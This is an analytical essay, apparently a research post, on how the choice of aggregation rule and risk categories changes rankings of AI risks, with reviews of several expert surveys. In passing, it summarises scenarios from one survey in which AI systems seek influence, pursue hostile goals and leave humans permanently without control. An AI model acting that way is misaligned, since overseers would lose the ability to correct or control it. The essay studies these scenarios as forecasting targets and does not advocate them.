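Very small probabilities are a separate problem. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events. Part of the reason is that each question about a rare event provides little evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of rare, independent events 1%, another gives each 0.1%, and the second is right. Each question adds on average only 0.0067 to the natural logarithm of the odds in the second forecaster's favour, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 (a logarithm of 3.0) would take about 445 questions. If the first forecaster is right, reaching the same odds in the first's favour would take about 213. The tournament had 38 resolved questions, and most of them weren't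 about rare events.

Near-term questions chosen for their connection to AI risk would help only a little. In a later project, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in two camps, one that put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. The participants considered how their views would change if various events did or didn't happen by 2030, and they expected even the most informative event to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The 2022 tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. The answers should improve the track records but probably won't show which camp is right.

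### Different weights for different risks

A forecaster may be a good judge of biology and a poor judge of AI. The results on climate technology and AI benchmarks suggest that the same can be true of whole groups, which seems a good reason to give each forecaster a separate weight for each risk. Cooke's classical model allows weights to vary by question, and Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels for separate fields where resources allow. But if the questions are logically connected, separate weights can produce probabilities that contradict each other.

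Suppose an AI specialist and a biologist each estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic and the chance of one designed with AI.

| Event | AI specialist | Biologist | Weight on AI specialist | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic designed with AI | 8% | 1% | 80% | 6.6% |
| Any engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 20% | 3.6% |

Each specialist's answers are consistent, but the combined answers are not. Every pandemic designed with AI is an engineered pandemic, yet the combined probability of the narrower event is nearly twice that of the broader one. A committee that bet on these figures would pay $6.60 for a ticket worth $100 if a pandemic designed with AI happens, and sell for $3.60 a ticket worth $100 if any engineered pandemic happens. It would lose at least $3 whatever happened. The arithmetic mean can't produce this contradiction if both questions use the same weights.

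As with medians, the fix is to choose some basic questions and calculate the rest. One could take the 3.6% for any engineered pandemic, which gives the biologist the most weight, and separately estimate the chance that its makers used AI. The AI specialist's answers imply 80% and the biologist's imply 50%. With 80% of the weight on the AI specialist, the combined figure is 74%, so the probability of an AI-designed pandemic is 74% × 3.6% = 2.7%.

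One could also start from the 6.6%, which gives the AI specialist most of the weight, and add the chance of an engineered pandemic designed without AI. The AI specialist puts that chance at 2% and the biologist at 1%, so giving the biologist 80% of the weight yields 1.2%, for a total of 7.8% for any engineered pandemic. Both repairs are consistent and weight the same two people by expertise, but the probability of an AI-designed pandemic is 2.7% under one and 6.6% under the other. If misalignment stood at 5%, the choice of basic questions would decide whether it ranked above or below AI-designed pandemics.

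## How dividing a risk into categories changes its rank

A ranking can list AI-designed pandemics as a separate entry or include them in a broader entry for misuse. Whoever writes the list makes that choice before any forecaster answers, and it can determine which risk ranks first. On the five-forecaster panel, misalignment ranks first under the arithmetic mean, with 16.5%. If the list divided misalignment into three ways of losing control, and every forecaster split their estimate equally among them, each would get 5.5%. Concentration would then rank first at 6.1% without any forecaster changing their mind.

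Dividing a risk into categories can lower its rank under any combining rule, even with a single forecaster, because a part is never more probable than the whole. Some rules distort the ranking further because the combined estimates for the parts do not add up to the combined estimate for the whole.

### One risk in three parts

Suppose three forecasters consider a risk X, such as misuse, that can happen in three mutually exclusive ways (a biological, chemical or cyber attack). Each forecaster gives a different one of these 9% and the other two 0.1% each, so all three put X at 9.2%. They all put a rival risk, Y, at 4%.

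| Event | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.07% | 0.46% | 0.1% |
| Part 2 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% | 3.07% | 0.46% | 0.1% |
| Part 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% | 3.07% | 0.46% | 0.1% |
| Sum of the parts | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| X as one question | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
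| Y | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If experts estimate X as a whole, X ranks above Y under all three rules. If they estimate its parts and someone adds up the results, X still ranks above Y under the arithmetic mean but falls far below it under the other two rules. If the parts are ranked separately, each falls below Y under all three rules.

The median lowers X to 0.3% because two of the three forecasters give each part only about 0.1%, even though every forecaster gives one part 9%. The geometric mean of odds has the same problem to a lesser degree. For each part, one forecaster's odds are 0.0989 and the other two forecasters' odds are 0.001, so the geometric mean is only 0.0046.

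Counting first choices gives yet another result. Each forecaster ranks a different part of X first, so the three parts get one first choice each and Y gets none. But splitting a risk can still move it out of first place. On the five-forecaster panel, concentration has three first choices. If forecasters 1, 2 and 3 each had a different form of concentration in mind, each form would get one, and misalignment would win with two.

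This distortion can also change which risk ranks first for the panel of five. Under the geometric mean of odds, misuse ranks first at 5.3%. Suppose misuse is divided into engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, and each forecaster's total stays the same. Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 put 95% of their misuse risk in pandemics, while forecasters 4 and 5 put 95% of theirs in cyberattacks. Taking the geometric mean of odds for each part and adding the results gives misuse just under 2.5%, behind misalignment at 3.2%. The arithmetic mean gives misuse 5.4% whether or not it is divided.

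### The marginalisation property

A rule has the marginalisation property if combining forecasters' estimates for each part of a risk and then adding the results gives the same answer as adding each forecaster's estimates and then combining the totals. The arithmetic mean has this property because the order of addition doesn't matter. A weighted mean also has it if each forecaster keeps the same weight for every question.

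*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out the main theorem, which Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980 and McConway in 1981. It concerns rules that combine several forecasters' complete and consistent sets of probabilities into one such set. Weighted arithmetic means are the only rules that meet two conditions. The combined probability of an event must depend only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event, and if the forecasters agree on every probability, the combined set must match theirs. McConway also showed that the first condition is equivalent to the marginalisation property.

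The reasoning is short if the condition about agreement is changed slightly, so that an event everyone gives 0% also gets a combined 0%. Take two exclusive events, A and B, that leave room for a third outcome. If everyone gives B 0%, the estimates for "A or B" are the same as those for A, so the combined probabilities must match too. "A or B" and A therefore have the same formula. The same argument applies to B, so all events share one formula. Since the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two separate probabilities, adding two sets of estimates must also add their results. The only formulas that do this without ever giving a negative answer multiply each estimate by a fixed weight and add the products. The weights must sum to 1 because a certain event must get 100%.

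The theorem needs at least three possible outcomes. With only two, such as a catastrophe and no catastrophe, there is nothing to split, and the geometric mean of odds meets the theorem's conditions. Dropping the condition about agreement allows slightly more rules. *Pooling operators with the marginalization property* (Genest, 1984) shows that the general formula can then include a fixed set of probabilities that ignores the forecasters, and can use some negative weights. For example, a rule might give 80% of the weight to the forecasters' mean and 20% to a fixed estimate of 1% for X. Its estimates would add up correctly, but it would put X at 7.6% when all three forecasters say 9.2%.

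Any other rule therefore has one of two faults. The median and the geometric mean of odds, applied to one risk at a time, give figures for the categories that don't add up to the figure for the whole risk. A rule that makes them add up has to let the figure for one risk depend on what experts think about others.

Dietrich and List give a practical reason to want the combined figure for each event to depend only on the estimates for that event. Nobody can then change the figure by adding or removing other items, so an organiser can't alter the chance of snow by adding a question about hail. With the median or the geometric mean of odds, an organiser who wanted X to look minor could ask about its three parts and publish the sum of the combined figures. The arithmetic mean prevents this, but the organiser could still list the parts separately so that Y ranks first.

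A rule that respects unanimous opinions can have both this property and external Bayesianity only if it copies one forecaster. Dietrich and List also question whether the property is always desirable. They see no reason why the combined probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on people's estimates for that odd combination when their views on snow and on wind are available. One answer is to apply the condition only to events that somebody wants to know about. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* gives the example of someone who cares about rain and a rise in interest rates but has no use for "rain or a rise in interest rates", and it extends the theory of linear pooling to such limited sets of events. The objection is weaker within a single AI risk, because "a biological, chemical or cyber attack" is close to what most people mean by misuse.

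### Partition dependence

A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one must happen. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out in *Geometric Pooling* that a geometric combination is defined only relative to a chosen partition. It is the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each possibility, scaled so that the results add up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds is the special case with two possibilities, the event and its absence. Because of the scaling, each combined probability depends on the forecasts for all the other possibilities.

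Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Their combined probability of no rain is 50% when the categories are rain and no rain, but slightly more than 50% when rain is split into heavy and light, even though neither forecaster believes the higher figure.

The effect is much larger for X. In the last row of the next table, the forecasters also disagree about whether the economy will boom, a question unrelated to X. Forecaster A gives 90% to a boom without X and 0.8% to neither a boom nor X, forecaster B gives 0.8% and 90%, and forecaster C gives 45.4% to each.

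| Partition | Combined probability of X |
|---|---|
| X; no X | 9.2% |
| Part 1; part 2 or 3; no X | 3.2% |
| Part 1; part 2; part 3; no X | 1.5% |
| X; a boom without X; neither | 24% |

All three forecasters put X at 9.2% in every row. If they disagree about which parts are likely, dividing X lowers its combined estimate, and dividing the futures without X raises it. With Y at 4%, X ranks above Y in the first and last rows and below it in the middle two.

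Defenders of the geometric rule answer that one should combine probabilities for the most detailed possibilities available, because the effect of the evidence is visible at that level. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, consider people who start with the same beliefs, each learn a true fact privately, and then announce their new probabilities. Combining these geometrically over the detailed states of the world can give the probabilities that someone who knew all of those facts would hold. The arithmetic mean fails to match that person's probabilities except in trivial cases.

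People can agree on the answer to a broad question and be wrong, and combining their answers to more detailed questions can reveal the error. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people each give two coin tosses a 1/3 chance of both landing heads, a 1/3 chance of both landing tails and a 1/6 chance of each mixed result. One then sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. Combining their updated probabilities for the four sequences geometrically gives 100% to heads then tails, which is correct. If someone had asked them only whether the tosses match, each would have said 2/3, and any average of their answers would also have been 2/3, although the tosses certainly don't match.

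The same could be true of X. Suppose the three forecasters began by giving X 23%, spread equally over its parts. Each then found separate evidence against two of the parts, and that evidence was 90 times less probable if one of those parts was coming than if it wasn't. Their estimates would then be exactly those in the first table. Two forecasters would have good evidence against each part, so someone with all the evidence would put X at about one in 27,000. In that case, even the geometric rule's 1.5% is far too high. But if the forecasters share the same evidence and one of them has the right model, the chance of X is 9.2% whichever of them it is, and the geometric rule gives a lower figure even though all three had the correct one.

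Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that the defence is of much practical use, because each person must report a probability for every sequence of tosses, and it would be easier to say what they saw. They also show that other rules recover the evidence equally well, and that combining probabilities over a less detailed partition loses some of it. Suppose one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and another sees 30 in a different 100. If they combine their probabilities for how biased the coin is, the result is the same as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, which is half the evidence they have.

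AI risks pose a further problem because nobody has a list of the most detailed possibilities. A biological attack can differ in pathogen, attacker and target, and each of those can be divided again. The rule's defenders have a good answer for coins and other problems where everyone agrees on the possible outcomes, but when a catastrophe has an open-ended list of causes, the forecast still depends on how finely someone divided them.

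### Risks that fit two headings

Categories can also overlap. A small group might seize power with a misaligned AI system, which would fit both misalignment and concentration of power. Suppose everyone accepts the same invented estimates: 2% for this kind of coup, 4% for other misalignment catastrophes, 3.5% for other forms of concentration and 4.5% for misuse.

| Where the coup counts | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | Ranks first |
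|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both headings | 6% | 4.5% | 5.5% | Misalignment |
| Misalignment only | 6% | 4.5% | 3.5% | Misalignment |
| Concentration only | 4% | 4.5% | 5.5% | Concentration |
| Neither | 4% | 4.5% | 3.5% | Misuse |

Depending on how the risks are divided into categories, any of the three can rank first, even with no disagreement about AI and no combining rule. If the four kinds of catastrophe can't happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 14%. The three headings add up to 16% if the coup is counted twice and 12% if it is left out.

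A similar problem arises when a list puts causes beside outcomes. Suppose the list also has a heading for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to design a pathogen. A weapon that people build with such a model fits both that heading and misuse. Assume that the weapon accounts for 3 of the 4.5 percentage points for misuse, that other harms from dangerous capabilities are put at 1.2%, and that the coup is not on the list. If the weapon counts only as misuse, misuse ranks first at 4.5% and dangerous capabilities last. If it counts only under dangerous capabilities, they rank first at 4.2% and misuse last at 1.5%.

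If forecasters decide for themselves, one might place the coup under misalignment, another under concentration and a third under both. Their answers for misalignment would be 6%, 4% and 6%, and their answers for concentration would be 3.5%, 5.5% and 5.5%. Anyone combining these numbers would treat different readings of the headings as a disagreement about the future.

### What a survey designer can do

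The easiest remedy is to include a rule in the questionnaire that assigns every borderline case to one category. The worked examples use one such rule, which classifies each case by who holds power at the end. This prevents double counting and stops experts from interpreting the categories differently, but the choice of rule still affects the ranking, as the table shows.

A designer can instead keep the overlapping headings and also ask for the chance that both apply. The chance of at least one of two events is the sum of their chances minus the chance of both, so the chance of misalignment or concentration is 6% + 5.5% − 2% = 9.5%. Arithmetic means preserve this relation if each expert's weight is the same for all three questions. Medians and geometric means of odds generally don't. A geometric combination over a partition needs a probability for each category in the partition, which the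 overlapping headings alone don't provide. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with people who have given probabilities for a die landing on a six, an even number and a number below four, but for nothing else.

The most thorough method is to build a partition from the combinations of answers to yes-or-no questions. Dietrich and List do this for a climate panel, asking whether greenhouse gases exceed a threshold, whether exceeding it causes ice-free Arctic summers, and whether Arctic summers are ice-free. One of the eight combinations is contradictory, so seven remain. A survey on AI could similarly ask whether humans lose control of AI systems, whether people use AI deliberately for mass harm, and whether a small group gains lasting control. Eight combinations are manageable, but asking one question for each of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues used would give nearly 17 million.

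To handle splitting, a designer can ask experts for the total first and then for each part's share. In the example with X, every rule would give a total of 9.2%, and averaging the shares would give each part a third of that. On the panel of five, misuse would stay first at 5.3% under the geometric mean of odds. Asking for the total first is another case of choosing basic questions and calculating the rest, an approach Dietrich and List (2013) study in a general form. Under various assumptions, this approach leads back to linear pooling, or at least to a single formula, for the basic questions. Treating the parts of X as the basic questions would bring back the 1.4%.

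A follow-up question can help to interpret very low estimates for parts. The designer could ask forecaster A how likely X would be if part 1 turned out to be impossible. The estimates in the table imply 0.2%. If A answers 8%, because attackers would switch to another method, then A didn't mean 0.1% for each of the other two parts. Correcting those estimates would remove much of the gap between the rules.

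## What published surveys rank first

Most AI risk surveys ask for the chance of a catastrophe of any kind. Few ask people to compare several AI risks, and those that do define their events so differently that their rankings are hard to compare. One of the most detailed is the 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues, which covers 24 risks.

### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. Some experts were invited and others volunteered, which may have favoured people who were already worried.

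Each expert who rated a risk divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The published probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the points given to the top level.

The top level covers human extinction and a "total surveillance state" as well as the million deaths or $100 billion in losses mentioned earlier. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published charts of the results, notes that experts had to use the highest level if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. An expert who expected AI-assisted fraud to cost $100 billion would therefore choose the same level as one who expected human extinction.

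Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new protections. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way because they did not ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Even so, the figures are easier to believe if many experts had financial losses in mind rather than millions of deaths.

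The table shows the risks closest to the three compared here, along with two others. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems have abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations | Named among top three concerns |
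|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | not given | 9% | see below |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% | see below |

The 17% for misalignment is inferred from the estimate with mitigations, which is eight points lower at 9%. Because of rounding, the 17% could be anywhere from 16% to 18%.

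If weapons and cyberattacks are counted as misuse, and power centralisation as concentration, misuse ranks first, concentration second and misalignment third, with or without mitigations. The match is loose, partly because the description of power centralisation that experts saw includes unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality, which are much milder than a small group taking lasting control. The top risk on the whole list, dangerous capabilities, fits none of the three categories because it can lead to catastrophe through misuse, misalignment or accident. If most of its 21.5% were moved to misalignment, misalignment would rank first, an example of the splitting problem.

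Mitigations change the rest of the list more. Environmental harm ties with weapons and dangerous capabilities at 12%, and inequality and unemployment tie with power centralisation at 11%. Competitive dynamics falls by about ten points. Experts had only a one-sentence description of the mitigations, so they may have pictured different policies.

### How firm the order is

The intervals in the table overlap heavily. They show how much each mean might vary if a different set of similar experts had answered, not how far it might be from the truth. Weapons leads power centralisation by 3 points, but the standard error of that lead (how much it would typically vary between samples) is about 4.5 points, estimated from the intervals by treating the two groups of experts as separate. A second panel could easily reverse the order. Dangerous capabilities leads false information, which has a mean of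 12.8%, by 8.7 points with a standard error of about 3.4, so that difference is probably real.

A larger problem is that the 24 means come from 24 different groups, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of these experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 120 in dangerous capabilities, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in power centralisation and only 34 in environmental harm. People often study a risk because it worries them, and Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas.

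To see how this could affect a ranking, suppose that in the five-forecaster panel, forecasters 4 and 5 rate misalignment, forecasters 1, 2 and 3 rate concentration, and everyone rates misuse.

| Rule | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 40% | 5.4% | 10% |
| Median | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 38% | 5.3% | 9.9% |

All three rules now rank misalignment first, although each ranked a different risk first when everyone answered every question. Without the sceptics' answers, most of the disagreement is gone. Agreement between rules is therefore weak evidence for a ranking when people choose which risks to rate. Real experts' choices are less neat, but the effect would be in the same direction.

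The width of each interval also shows roughly how much the experts disagreed. For a mean of n answers, a 95% interval is about 3.92 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. The interval for power centralisation is 12.7 points wide and 80 experts rated it, so:

standard deviation ≈ 12.7 × √80 / 3.92 ≈ 29 percentage points

The same calculation gives a spread of about 29 points for weapons and cyberattacks. Since no probability can be below zero, answers with a mean of 18% can only spread that far if some experts gave well over 50%. One pattern that fits is 77% of the experts answering 2% and the other 23% answering 71%, which would give a mean of about 18% but a median of 2%.

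Other patterns fit equally well, so this calculation cannot show which risk has the highest median. The paper reports the probabilities of catastrophe as means, and MIT FutureTech's charts also show averages, so the published figures don't show whether using the median would change the order. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could calculate the medians and the geometric means of odds. A change of order is quite possible because the answers are so spread out and the gaps between the risks are so small.

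### Severity scores and top concerns

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* ranks the "most severe" risks by multiplying the probability of each level of harm by the level's number, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and adding the results. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tie for first at 3.49, followed by power centralisation at 3.47 and false information at 3.44.

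These scores treat every step between levels as the same size, although the financial thresholds rise at least a hundredfold at each step. In an invented example, risk A has a 20% chance of a catastrophic loss and an 80% chance of a substantial one, while risk B has a 50% chance of a severe loss and a 50% chance of a substantial one. Risk B scores higher, 3.5 against 3.4, but risk A has the larger expected loss. A catastrophic loss is at least $100 billion, so A's expected loss is at least $20 billion. A severe loss is at most $10 billion and a substantial one at most $100 million, so B's expected loss is at most about $5 billion. The score works somewhat like averaging on a logarithmic scale, which helps explain how false information can rank in the top five with a lower chance of catastrophe than misalignment.

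The question about top concerns avoids the problem of different groups because every expert chose up to three risks from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them, so the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as it would be by chance. It led power centralisation by at most nine people.

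PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts misalignment at 18% on this question. That figure needs checking, because the same article lists fraud and scams as the most common choice, whereas the paper lists weapons and cyberattacks. If the 18% is correct, the three risks rank in the same order as they do by mean probability.

Some other risks ranked very differently by concern than by severity. Overreliance on AI, for example, came eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice risks outside their own field more easily, or care about harms that the severity scale misses.

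### Shares of a catastrophe

An earlier survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), put misalignment and misuse in a single list and reported both medians and means. In August 2020, they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to give the probability that each of several scenarios was responsible.

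Three of the five named scenarios are forms of misalignment:

- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems learn to seek influence by accident of training, and humans permanently lose control once the systems are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans gradually lose some of their influence over the future.

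The other two were a war that would not have become a catastrophe without AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. A sixth option covered everything else. No scenario was specifically about concentration of power.

| | Each of the five named scenarios | "Other scenarios" |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% to 12.5% | 20% |
| Mean | 15% to 18% | 25% |

"Other scenarios" ranks first under both rules, which is little help in deciding what to work on. Among the five named scenarios, there is no clear leader under either rule, because the researchers' individual rankings differed so much that they largely cancelled out. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. For the scenario with a single dominant system, a quarter of the answers were 5% or lower and a quarter were 20% or higher.

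Clarke and colleagues compare this disagreement with a hypothetical case in which the respondents form six equal camps, each certain of a different option. The average distance from the mean would then be about 28 percentage points. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points. The respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

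Misalignment ranks first when the scenarios are grouped. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, compared with 10% to 12.5% each for misuse and war. The separate medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to only 30% to 37.5%. Misalignment also ranks first by mean, with a total of 45% to 54%, compared with 30% to 36% for misuse and war together.

The survey asked only what share of the total risk each catastrophe accounts for, so even a clear first place would not show which catastrophe is most probable. Someone who thinks AI is almost harmless has as much influence on the ranking as someone who expects disaster. In the invented example below, three people each divide the risk between misalignment and misuse.

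| Person | Chance of any AI catastrophe | Misalignment's share | Misuse's share | Chance of misalignment catastrophe | Chance of misuse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| C | 1% | 10% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 33% | 67% | 13.4% | 3.9% |

Averaging the shares puts misuse first by two to one, but averaging the probabilities puts misalignment first by more than three to one. The second result better answers the survey's question, because someone who learned that a catastrophe had happened should trust A far more than B or C. If the three had equal weights beforehand, Raiffa's rule would give A about 96% of the weight afterwards, and misalignment's share would be 77%. The median probability is 0.9% for misuse and 0.1% for misalignment, so the ranking also depends on whether the mean or the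 median is used.

The survey also predates every AI system now in wide use, and 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate for the single dominant system since entering the field. Respondents could skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the medians in this survey, too, may come from different groups of people.

### What safety leaders would fund

In February 2026, 59 people who lead or shape work on AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before an invitation-only conference and allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the nine people who gave 70% or more raised the mean above the median. The question covered all causes together, so the answers can't be used to rank one risk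 against another.

In a separate question, respondents used a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more") to say whether the people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each area.

| Area | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled takeover by humans | +0.78 |
| Making a surviving future better | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Safety leaders scored concentration above misalignment, but the scores measure the value of the next unit of effort, given what people already spend, rather than the probability of each risk. A respondent can therefore favour the less probable risk, as in the earlier example with invented budgets. One respondent said that their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Another wanted less spending on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, which is a judgement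 about who will act, not about how likely an attack is.

The first and last rows would probably keep their order under a different rule. On human takeover, 43 of the 59 respondents answered "more" or "much more", so the median answer is at least "more". The score for misaligned AI doesn't show that respondents were split. Those who gave AI an even chance of being able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, while those who expected this later leaned clearly towards spending less.

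The question was also ambiguous. A critic pointed out that some respondents may have read it as asking how to divide a fixed budget, where raising one area meant cutting another. Others may have thought every area deserved to grow. A mean score just below zero for misaligned AI could come from either group.

The same critic objected more strongly to the choice of respondents. In the critic's view, the organisers invited people partly because they already belonged to one circle of opinion, and gave them memos urging more work on human takeover. These memos were widely read, and some were by senior figures in that circle. The organisers then polled the guests and presented the result as the opinion of leaders in the field. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

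One of the organisers replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the questionnaire before reading them. This weakens the claim that the memos produced the result, but not the claim about the guest list. An event on existential risk will attract people who take such risks seriously. Several groups with different views had few or no representatives, and no aggregation rule can supply the answers of people who were not surveyed.

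### AI and engineered pathogens

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared AI with dangers from other sources. Its bar of 800 million deaths corresponds to 10% of humanity dying within five years. The tournament's main report, published in 2023, gives these medians for events by 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
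| Catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Subject experts and superforecasters both rank AI first at both levels of harm, but they differ on how far ahead it is. The experts think extinction by AI is three times as probable as extinction by an engineered pathogen, while the superforecasters think it is 38 times as probable. The experts on AI and the experts on pathogens are different people, so their ranking has the same weakness as the one from the 24 groups in the Delphi study. The superforecasters' comparison is better because they answered both questions.

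Neither row isolates a single cause of AI catastrophe. An engineered pathogen might have nothing to do with AI, and a catastrophe caused by AI could come from misalignment or misuse. The tournament also had no category for lasting control by a small group. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about whether misalignment or misuse should rank first.

Individual answers varied widely. Seven of the superforecasters and subject experts gave extinction by AI a probability of exactly zero. Among the rest, the lowest 5% of answers were below about one in a million and the highest 5% were above 37%. That highest 5% alone would add at least 1.8 percentage points to an arithmetic mean, nearly five times the median superforecaster's estimate.

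With the zeros included, the geometric mean of odds for extinction by AI is zero. AI would then rank below engineered pathogens unless someone had also given pathogens a zero. Replacing the zeros with a small number avoids this, but the result then depends on the number chosen. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, seven of whom answered zero, using one in a billion instead of one in a million would divide the combined odds by 1.6. That wouldn't close a gap of 38 to 1, but it could decide a ranking as close as the one between weapons and power centralisation.

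Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%. The superforecasters' figure was about an eighth of that. Both groups did badly on questions about AI progress, so their records give little reason to prefer either figure.

### Deaths and democracies

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports on a wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The question about AI catastrophe used the tournament's threshold of more than 10% of people dying within five years. Forecasters answered it for two scenarios, one where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

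| Median expert's probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one, so AI's rank among the world's dangers depends heavily on how fast it improves.

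The question closest to concentration of power was about authoritarian government in the world's ten largest economies. The Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least four will be authoritarian by 2040, which would mean at least two of the eight that are now democracies becoming authoritarian.

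Ranking the 25% above the 10% would put concentration of power first, but the two numbers are for very different events. The 10% is for hundreds of millions of deaths by 2100, while the 25% is for two countries falling below a threshold on an index by 2040. Those countries could fall below it without AI playing any part, and they could become democracies again ten years later. Lasting control over everyone else would be a much larger change.

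Comparing concentration with misalignment requires probabilities that are missing, so the ones added here are invented. If there is an even chance that AI made the backsliding possible and an even chance that nobody could ever reverse it, the 25% becomes 6.25%. If the chance of permanence is instead one in ten, it becomes 1.25%. If misalignment accounts for half of the 10% for AI catastrophe, or 5%, concentration ranks above misalignment in the first case and below it in the second. The two dates still don't match. Using either mean instead of the median would not help, because the estimates are for different events.

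The panel also estimated the chance of a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median estimates were a 62% chance that this happens by 2050 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 16% by 2031. In the Delphi study, the mean for dangerous capabilities alone was higher, at 21.5% by 2030, even though the threshold was a million deaths.

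Part of that gap comes from the intangible harms that the Delphi scale also counts, and from harm that builds up gradually without any single event. Part may come from comparing a mean with a median, and the two panels also contain different people. The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes, so moving a number from one survey's ranking to the other's would be a mistake.

### The rankings side by side

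| Survey | What people compared | Rule | What ranks first | Could another rule change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, probabilities | 24 AI risks reaching a broad "catastrophic" level by 2030 | Arithmetic mean | Dangerous capabilities; misuse among the three risks | Quite possibly, since the leads are small and the answers widely spread |
| Saeri and colleagues, concerns | The same 24 risks, with up to three choices each | Count of choices | Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes, mean probability puts dangerous capabilities slightly ahead |
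| Clarke and colleagues | Five scenarios and "other", given an AI existential catastrophe | Median and mean | "Other scenarios" under both | Grouping matters more, and puts misalignment first under both rules |
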